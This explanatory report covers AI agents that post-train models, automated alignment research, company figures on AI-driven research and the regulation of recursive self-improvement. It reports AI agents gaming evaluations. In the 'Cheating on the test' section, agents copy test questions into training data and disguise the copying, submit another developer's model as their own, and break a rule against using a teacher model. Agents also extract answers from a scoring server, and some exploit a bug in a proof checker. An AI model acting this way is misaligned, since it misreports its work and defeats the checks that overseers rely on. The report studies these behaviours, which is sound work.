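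In one of 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma 3 4B at writing Python functions. It searched for a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove test questions and began training on 203,178 examples. The training timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38 per cent complete. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing configuration file, and the model scored 28.7 per cent. Claude used the remaining time to train on 30,000 examples, which raised the score to 37.3 per cent. The untrained model had solved none of the 20 problems in Claude's first test. The run took 104 turns without human intervention and cost $4.62 in fees for Claude.

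The overall score gives each benchmark $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

where $s_i^{\text{official}}$ is the average score of the versions that the models' own developers post-trained, and $s_i^{\text{base}}$ that of the untrained models. With these weights, closing the whole gap on any one benchmark is worth the same 6.2 points, so the overall score shows the average share of the gap that an agent closes. The untrained models score 7.5 and the official ones 51.1. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original test of March 2026, scored 23.2 and so closed 36 per cent of the gap.

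By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) had raised the score to 39.0, enough to close 72 per cent of the gap. The table shows both results, averaged over the four base models.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Opus 4.6 | TrainExplorer | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools (BFCL) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
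| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

Some of this gain is easy, because the untrained models often answer correctly but in the wrong format. A few worked examples in the prompt raise their score to 18.1 without any training. Rank and colleagues therefore expected agents to reach about 30 fairly quickly and further gains to be much harder. Several agents have now passed 30, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 36.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 32.9, both running in their companies' ordinary coding tools.

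The comparison with the official models is uneven. Their developers used thousands of GPU hours where the agents had ten, but they had to produce one general-purpose model, while an agent trains a separate model for each benchmark. One agent raised Gemma 3 4B to 89 per cent on BFCL, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version, but a model trained for that single skill would probably be a poor general assistant.

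### How much of the recipe is the agent's own

The agents in the original test were free to choose their training method and nearly always fine-tuned on example answers. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always after fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent. Most agents rewrote their training script several times but changed the data and settings instead of the method. Chen, Yang and colleagues object in *Agent^2 RL-Bench* that such benchmarks reward fine-tuning so well that they leave reinforcement learning largely untested. Their own six tasks require agents to build complete reinforcement learning pipelines.

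*TrainExplorer* addresses the narrow choice of methods by giving its agents more options. A planning agent first selects strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers. One agent then proposes a change, a second builds and runs it, and a third compares the result with an earlier run. Each round changes only one component, so the third agent can tell what caused any difference. The system runs on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which scored 31.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, without this structure. TrainExplorer switched to a different training strategy in 37.5 per cent of cases, compared with 9.5 per cent for Claude Code. In a test with the smallest base model, removing the planning stage lowered the score from 37.8 to 32.5.

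*AutoTrainess* (2026) also builds in human expertise, through structured tools for each stage of training. GPT-5.4 scored 26.9 with these tools and 19.0 in OpenAI's own coding program. Some of these agents' success therefore comes from applying recipes that people have already worked out and published.

Distillation plays a limited part in these scores. Rank and colleagues gave the agents access to an OpenAI model for grading some of the tests and forbade them to use it for anything else, which rules out the easiest way to get a strong teacher. They think catching up with the official models will probably take distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods. One result suggests that help with data can make a large difference. GLM-4.7 scored 7.5 in the original test, no better than leaving the models untrained, but 33.4 with ANDES, a system that gives the agent a tool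 for generating data. The software around the model also differed, so the tool may not account for the whole gain.

### Cheating on the test

An agent that chooses its own training data can include the test questions in it. Rank and colleagues audited a group of agents and found 23 suspected violations by five of them. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, accounted for 12 of these in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into the training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the GPQA test into its training data and repeated them ten times. Kimi K2.5 failed to train a working model and submitted Qwen's official version instead.

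GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke the rule against using the OpenAI model as a teacher. Early in the run it noted the rule and looked for public data. About seven hours in, after several failed attempts at training, it had the OpenAI model write examples anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the agent could still see.

These agents all had instructions not to cheat. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports that unconstrained agents cheated in four of five preliminary runs of PostTrainBench, though five runs are too few to give a reliable rate. Protecting the test becomes a larger job as agents take over more of the training, and later projects have added safeguards. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) keeps the evaluation programs out of the agent's reach and records a digital fingerprint of every data source, so people can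 later check what the model trained on.

### Claude as a researcher

Agents in PostTrainBench have to produce a better model, and they can do so with known methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, agents had to improve the methods themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied, training a strong model on a weak model's labels. They scored the results by the same measure, the share of the performance gap recovered.

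The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The models predicted which of two chat replies people would prefer. Each agent worked on its own but shared findings and code with the others. The agents could propose ideas, write code, train models and submit predictions to a server that returned the score. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent after five days and a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

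Many of their ideas are easy to follow. One, which scored 0.75, measures how well each weak label fits the way the strong model already groups similar examples, and trains only on the best-fitting half. This uses what the strong model has already learned to filter out the weak teacher's mistakes. Another, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and corrects it before training.

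The human score is a weak benchmark. Two people working for seven days put in far fewer than 800 hours, and they were tuning old methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, which let them fit a method to the test. Wen and colleagues saw agents try many random starting points and keep whichever happened to score best. Some extracted the answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. On programming problems, another ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers had foreseen none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught and used the chat data for the main result because it was harder to exploit.

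Applying the finished methods to other data gives better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in programming, where the best human-tuned method recovered about half as much. The second-best recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made the student worse at programming.

The trial at production scale failed. Wen and colleagues used one of the methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 on a similar task, and its score rose by half a point, which could be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it was the label-correcting method, which had scored 0.78. Nobody has reported trying the method that scored 0.97 on a production model. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out the larger model's judgements well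 enough. They also note that the agents tend to find tricks suited to one dataset and one pair of models.

In terms of Epoch AI's phases, the agents did nearly all the designing, building, running and analysing. People chose the problem, built the datasets and the scoring server, and checked for cheating. They also gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had. Making the agents follow a fixed sequence of steps also hurt, because it kept them from running small experiments before large ones. Anthropic chose this problem because, unlike most research problems, it has a single number to optimise.

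### What the companies have measured

Three companies published figures in 2026 on how far AI has taken over their own research. They measured different things.

| Company | Main measurement | Where synthetic data and distillation come in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Code written, staff estimates, tests of Claude | Not measured |
| OpenAI, September | Running time and output of coding agents | Counted only if a coding agent does the work |
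| Google DeepMind, October | Overall speed of AI research | Part of the total, with no separate figure |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines regardless of their value. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was lower, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

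Anthropic's tests of Claude come closer to measuring research skill. In one, models have to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In another test, Anthropic asked models what to do next at 129 points where a researcher had made a poor choice. Another Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude is therefore much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them.

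OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, a figure Fortune (2026) highlighted in its coverage. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whatever the agent achieves. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than people worked. OpenAI also reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but the company's computing power had also grown.

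OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases. In January most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output. Output is a rough measure of planning, because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence. But OpenAI also says that people still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue.

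These figures mostly measure what goes into research. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, distinguishes them from measures of output, such as how fast new models improve. Output cannot be measured until the improvement appears in a model, and it is hard to separate AI's contribution from that of people and computing power.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI is automating some components while people remain involved. Yet according to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, the same report puts AI's share of the company's production code above 75 per cent, and the share of code changes with heavy AI input rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September.

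A large increase in code and a nearly unchanged pace can both be real. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

By Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one task is limited by the share of total time that task takes. If writing code took 40 per cent of research time and became eight times faster, research would go about 1.5 times faster. The gain would be smaller if people then had to spend longer reviewing the code, as Anthropic reports that its staff do. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve agent sped up a key part of Gemini's training software by 23 per cent. This shortened training by only about 1 per cent, because that part took up about a twentieth of the time.

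Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now heads Google DeepMind, gave a more favourable account. The Financial Times reported on 29 November that he considered recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, with four versions in five weeks. Faisal points out that this wording is the newspaper's summary and that the interview gives no figure for the effect. Earlier that month, Kavukcuoglu had said on a podcast that agents controlled only part of the computing power used to train the next Gemini generation and that people still set the direction.

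Kavukcuoglu's account and the October report may both be accurate. The report covers Argon, the first of the four models, and the other three came out later. AI can also contribute a great deal to a model without making the overall pace much faster. Where the two conflict, the report is the stronger evidence, because its purpose was to assess the pace of research, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking as the head of a laboratory whose parent company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on AI infrastructure this year.

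None of the three companies separates the effect of teacher models from that of AI-written code. Faisal lists generating training data among the jobs that AI now does at Google, alongside designing architectures, tuning settings and debugging, but gives no breakdown. OpenAI's count would include an agent that writes a program for generating training data, but presumably not the teacher model that the program runs, even if that model writes billions of tokens. To separate the two effects, a company would have to report how many hours its staff and contractors once spent writing and grading examples, and how many they spend now.

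## Whether models training models amounts to self-improvement

Counting those hours would show how much work models have taken over, but not whether AI is improving itself, which also requires each better model to help produce the next improvement.

### Four degrees of self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes self-improvement as a spectrum in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). At one end, companies have for years used models to write data filters and to make chips calculate more efficiently. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei says AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. The table divides the spectrum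 into four degrees.

| Degree | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Performs a task in a process that people run | Labelling web pages for quality |
| Teacher of a weaker model | Passes on ability it already has | DeepSeek-R1 and its small students |
| Teacher of a stronger successor | Supplies data or rewards to a model that surpasses it | o3 writing a curriculum for GPT-5 |
| Self-sustaining process | Builds a better successor, which does the same, with little human direction | None known publicly |

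The last degree differs from the others in more than the removal of people. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers by what a system improves and by who approves the change. A system can improve its behaviour in use, its weights, the evaluator that judges its work, or the research process. A person may review every change or only audit the results of an automatic check, or the system may approve its own changes.

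The main distinction is between bounded and open-ended improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves as judged by a fixed evaluator outside itself. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the evaluator or the method of improvement, and nothing outside the system stays fixed.

By this definition AlphaZero was bounded, because the rules of chess always determined who had won. Kimi K2 came closer to being unbounded because its judge changed during training, but that judge was still grounded in outside evidence from tasks with verifiable results. Chen, Wang and Qu find that nearly all the papers they surveyed describe bounded self-refinement, usually with a person auditing the outcome. Their survey covers only published research, so it may miss the most advanced work inside companies.

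### Does a teacher raise the frontier?

The case for calling this a meaningful step begins with existing loops in which AI helps to improve later AI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes three ways AI can do this. It can design better code and hardware. It can produce proofs, software tools and written reasoning that later models learn from. Groups of agents can also specialise and reinvest the resources they save. Synthetic data and distillation belong to the second of these, which the report compares to cultural evolution, where each generation of people learns from books that earlier ones wrote.

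Genewein and colleagues consider weak loops that still involve people "arguably already at play", citing automated network design, automated tuning of training settings and AI-assisted chip design. They are more cautious about data, where they say such a loop may already be running and will plausibly grow. This is partly because a company with very many users already pays for its models to produce a great deal of step-by-step reasoning, and it can train the next model on the best of it.

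Most distillation, however, only spreads ability. DeepSeek could train a thousand students on R1's answers without making R1 any better.

But a small student can also help to build stronger models. Guha and colleagues could run more than 1,000 experiments on data recipes because their student was small. Small models can also write training text for larger ones, as SmolLM2 did, or pass on the effects of their reinforcement learning, as in Direct-OPD. None of these results involved a frontier model. For frontier models, the best public evidence is still OpenAI's statement about o3 and GPT-5, which doesn't quantify o3's contribution.

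Cheaper data also supports the case for calling this self-improvement, because a team that doesn't have to pay or wait for annotators can start its next experiment sooner. But companies still spend heavily on experts, so part of the cost has moved to work that models do less well.

Anthropic told investors that savings of this kind compound. In a video made before the company's stock market listing and transcribed by Willison (2026), co-founder Tom Brown describes "compute multipliers", improvements that let a company train an equally good model with less computation. A fourfold multiplier followed by a 1.5-fold one makes training six times as efficient. Brown expects Claude to find such multipliers by itself, so that their number grows faster and faster.

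The multiplication is correct, but it does not imply acceleration. If researchers find one fourfold multiplier every year, efficiency grows at a constant rate of fourfold a year. Growth speeds up only if each multiplier makes the next one larger or quicker to find, and the video, which was a sales pitch, gives no evidence of that.

### Who chooses the aims and checks the work

People still choose the aims in every case described so far, including that of Anthropic's automated researchers. Chen, Wang and Qu divide this bottleneck into telling whether a research direction has worked and deciding what is worth evaluating. Better verifiers would make the first easier, but no verifier can do the second.

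OpenAI expects models to take over some of these choices. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher that can set its own questions by March 2028, but says it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement.

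People's involvement rules out the last degree in the table, but the loop could still accelerate with people in it. If a researcher spends a day choosing among ideas that agents then test for a month, human judgement sets the direction of the research but hardly slows it down.

A lack of verifiers is a more serious obstacle. Chen, Wang and Qu rank the signals that systems learn from, from formal proof checkers as the strongest to a model's unaided opinion of its own work as the weakest. The improvement researchers have demonstrated follows this ranking. Their survey also cites evidence that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse. A loop that works well in mathematics and programming may therefore not work for choosing a research topic or judging an essay.

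Developers can extend checking with rubrics and judge models, but the student may then learn to produce answers that score well with the judge without being better. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI could also create new tests automatically, or that developers could reward progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery. Feedback on such goals is rare and slow, and the researchers consider the evaluation of general superhuman ability an unsolved problem.

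Even an exact check can fail when many agents are trying to pass it. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually started a boycott. The experimenters believe these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call for help. That offers some hope for using AI to monitor AI, but without such monitoring, a training loop that relied on this checker would have rewarded agents for exploiting the bug.

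### How much faster research can go

If a model instantly does work that used to take up a share $p$ of research time, Amdahl's law reduces to a speed-up of

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

Suppose that building datasets and grading take 25 per cent of research time, an invented figure because no company has published the real one. Automating both completely would make research at most 1.33 times as fast, so a twelve-month project would take at least nine months. If people then had to spend a tenth of the original research time checking the model's work, research would be at most 1.18 times as fast.

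The gain rises steeply as automation nears completion. Automating the work that takes up half of research time doubles the speed of research, automating 90 per cent makes it 10 times faster, and 95 per cent makes it 20 times faster. Automating the last few tasks can therefore matter more than automating all the earlier ones, so a long list of automated tasks is a poor guide to the overall pace.

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same. When data takes almost no time to produce, developers may use a hundred times as much instead of finishing early, and get a better model in the same time. The law does not measure that benefit. It also describes a single speed-up, and does not cover whether the resulting model will lead to another.

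### Gains that shrink and gains that grow

Suppose the first round of improvement adds $g$ points to a model's score, and each later round adds $r$ times as much as the one before. After $n$ rounds the total is

$$g\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

The total approaches but never exceeds $g/(1-r)$ if $r$ is below one, and grows without limit if $r$ is above one. The table uses a first gain of 10 points on a scale with no maximum.

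| Each round adds | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much as the last | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 times as much | 27.1 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1.1 times as much | 33.1 | 159.4 | None |

A process can thus improve itself many times and still gain very little overall. The last two rows also show how hard it is to predict the outcome from early results. After three rounds they differ by only 6 points, which a change in the data or the number of chips could easily cause.

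Bao and colleagues tested chains in which each model taught the next, and each extra step lost a little, so a loop that only passes on what the first model knew does not produce more capable models. Loops with a verifier or another source of new information could do better, but nobody has published a value of $r$ for several generations of frontier models.

### Gain, closure and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, examines what determines whether gains grow. The model in the paper describes a whole research organisation, including its people, and reduces the question to one number:

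$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi\, a}{\sigma}$$

The gain $a$ measures how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. Closure $\chi$ is the fraction of that potential gain that survives testing, training and release to reach the next model. The hardening rate $\sigma$ measures how much harder further progress becomes after the improvement. The effect of an extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next when $\mathcal{R}$ is above one and fades when it is below one.

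Suppose, for example, that an improvement could make research 8 per cent more productive, half of that benefit is realised, and the next discoveries are 5 per cent harder to make. Then $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.5 × 8 / 5, or 0.8, and the effect fades. If better testing means three quarters of the benefit is realised, $\mathcal{R}$ rises to 1.2 and the effect grows.

Burtsev points out that closure in this sense can be high even when people are involved, as in a company whose staff quickly assess and adopt AI-generated ideas, and that a fully autonomous system has low closure if its ideas fail their tests. More money, chips or staff speed up research but do not by themselves change $\mathcal{R}$.

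Using teacher models raises the gain if each better teacher writes better data for its successor. Automatic grading can raise closure by letting more ideas through. A one-time saving on data, however large, only raises the general pace of research.

Further progress probably gets substantially harder over time. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate that keeping computer chips improving steadily takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They reply that a company could run 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, whereas training people takes years. But those researchers would still need chips to run experiments, and building better chips takes physical work that software cannot speed up indefinitely.

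The delay $\tau$ is the time between an improvement in AI and its effect on the research that follows. It does not change $\mathcal{R}$, but it limits how fast a growing effect can grow. However quickly the laboratory works, the growth rate cannot exceed

$$\frac{\ln \mathcal{R}}{\tau}$$

With an $\mathcal{R}$ of 1.2 and a delay of half a year, the effect of an extra improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double. A self-amplifying loop can therefore look like ordinary progress for years.

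Burtsev illustrates the model with several scenarios that differ only in the gain. Each scenario gives the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence at roughly human level, and until superintelligence, which is far more capable.

| Scenario | Gain | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| Feedback, never self-amplifying | 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
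| Weakly self-amplifying for a time | 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Strongly self-amplifying for a time | 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

These scenarios are not forecasts. Burtsev took the 24 years from expert surveys and placed AGI and superintelligence at 50 and 80 per cent of the way to an assumed ceiling. No one has measured the gain, closure or hardening rate of a real laboratory. In the second row, feedback never amplifies itself but still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years, so partial automation can matter a great deal without being recursive self-improvement in the strong sense. Self-amplification always ends in these scenarios because progress gets harder near the ceiling, although a new discovery could raise the ceiling and restart it.

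The model also covers several companies that learn from each other. Suppose two laboratories each have an $\mathcal{R}$ of 0.7, too low to amplify anything alone, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is 1.1, which is above 1, so the two laboratories together are self-amplifying. If only one laboratory learns from the other, the largest eigenvalue stays at 0.7.

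A company that trains on a competitor's answers catches up faster, but it adds to a shared loop of improvement only if the competitor also gains something useful, such as a published method it can adopt. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the one-way dependence in *How to pace the US frontier*, where they argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the models available to distil from would be less capable.

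### Where companies and regulators draw the line

Rules cannot refer to a number that nobody can measure, so they use substitutes. The table compares three of them.

| Rule | What triggers it | How it treats a teacher's help |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | What the new model can do | Counts only through its effect on ability |
| Waiting period | A frontier model much stronger than earlier ones | Forbids it for a time if it improves a future frontier model |
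| EU compute threshold | More than $10^{25}$ operations in training | Counts the cost of unpublished synthetic data |

Capability thresholds are the oldest approach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary safety framework, and OpenAI used its own to rate GPT-6 Astra a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants such frameworks to be mandatory and enforced from outside. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei has a similar plan, which would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

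In AI research, an ability such as doing an intern's work is easier to test for than a feedback loop. But self-amplification could begin well before or well after a model passes any particular test, if Burtsev is right that it depends on the whole research process.

Anthropic briefly tried restricting tasks instead. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, hidden safeguards made the model less helpful with building pre-training pipelines, distributed training systems and AI chips. The company expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison reports that Anthropic backed down after widespread anger among researchers.

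Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, a company could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to help improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment. That period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Safety and security work is exempt.

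The proposed law, as Lifland quotes it, would stop a new model from writing training data or grading answers for its successor, since both enhance a future frontier model. It would apparently still allow the company to distil the new model into a small, cheap one. According to *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Anthropic's promise covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". That includes small models but leaves unclear whether routinely producing training data counts as research.

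Forecasters expect the wait to have a modest effect. The table gives estimates from a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first two columns of results come from Lifland, a member of the group, and the last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
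|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The effect is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Both estimates rest on the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

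In Burtsev's terms, a waiting period lengthens the delay and leaves $\mathcal{R}$ unchanged. Adding a 60-day wait to the earlier example would raise the minimum doubling time from 1.9 to 2.5 years. The loop would still amplify itself, but people would have more time to examine each model before it influences the next.

Critics disagree about what to do instead. Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short and wants development to stop. Even if six more generations of Claude came between the start of a runaway loop and dangerous capabilities, the waits would total only 84 days. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants longer waits, and he thinks capping the computing power that companies use for AI research is more promising than capability thresholds.

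The AI researcher Jeremy Howard opposes slowing down, but in a thread that Willison quotes, he suggests a rule for those who favour it. The company with the best model would not use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. Howard says that the frontier then could not advance, by definition. But a competitor could use the best model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier.

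The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding, explain how to count computation involving a teacher model. If a developer generates synthetic data and does not publish it, the computation used to generate it counts, including for samples the developer discards. The computation used to generate publicly available synthetic data does not count, nor does the computation used to train a reward model or a teacher used for distillation.

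The difference can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations. One trillion of those tokens are unpublished synthetic text, selected from 10 trillion that a teacher model of the same size generated. Generating all 10 trillion took another $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which brings the total to $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ and puts the model above the threshold. If the developer had taken the same synthetic text from a public collection, the model would have stayed below it.

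This method counts the computation used to generate training data but does not measure the ability the student gains from that data. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student on R1's answers took roughly $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, about 0.02 per cent of the threshold, yet it brought the student close to R1 in competition mathematics. The guidelines would also count the computation used to train the student's base model, but not that used to train R1. A small student of a very powerful teacher could therefore fall far below the threshold, although the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.
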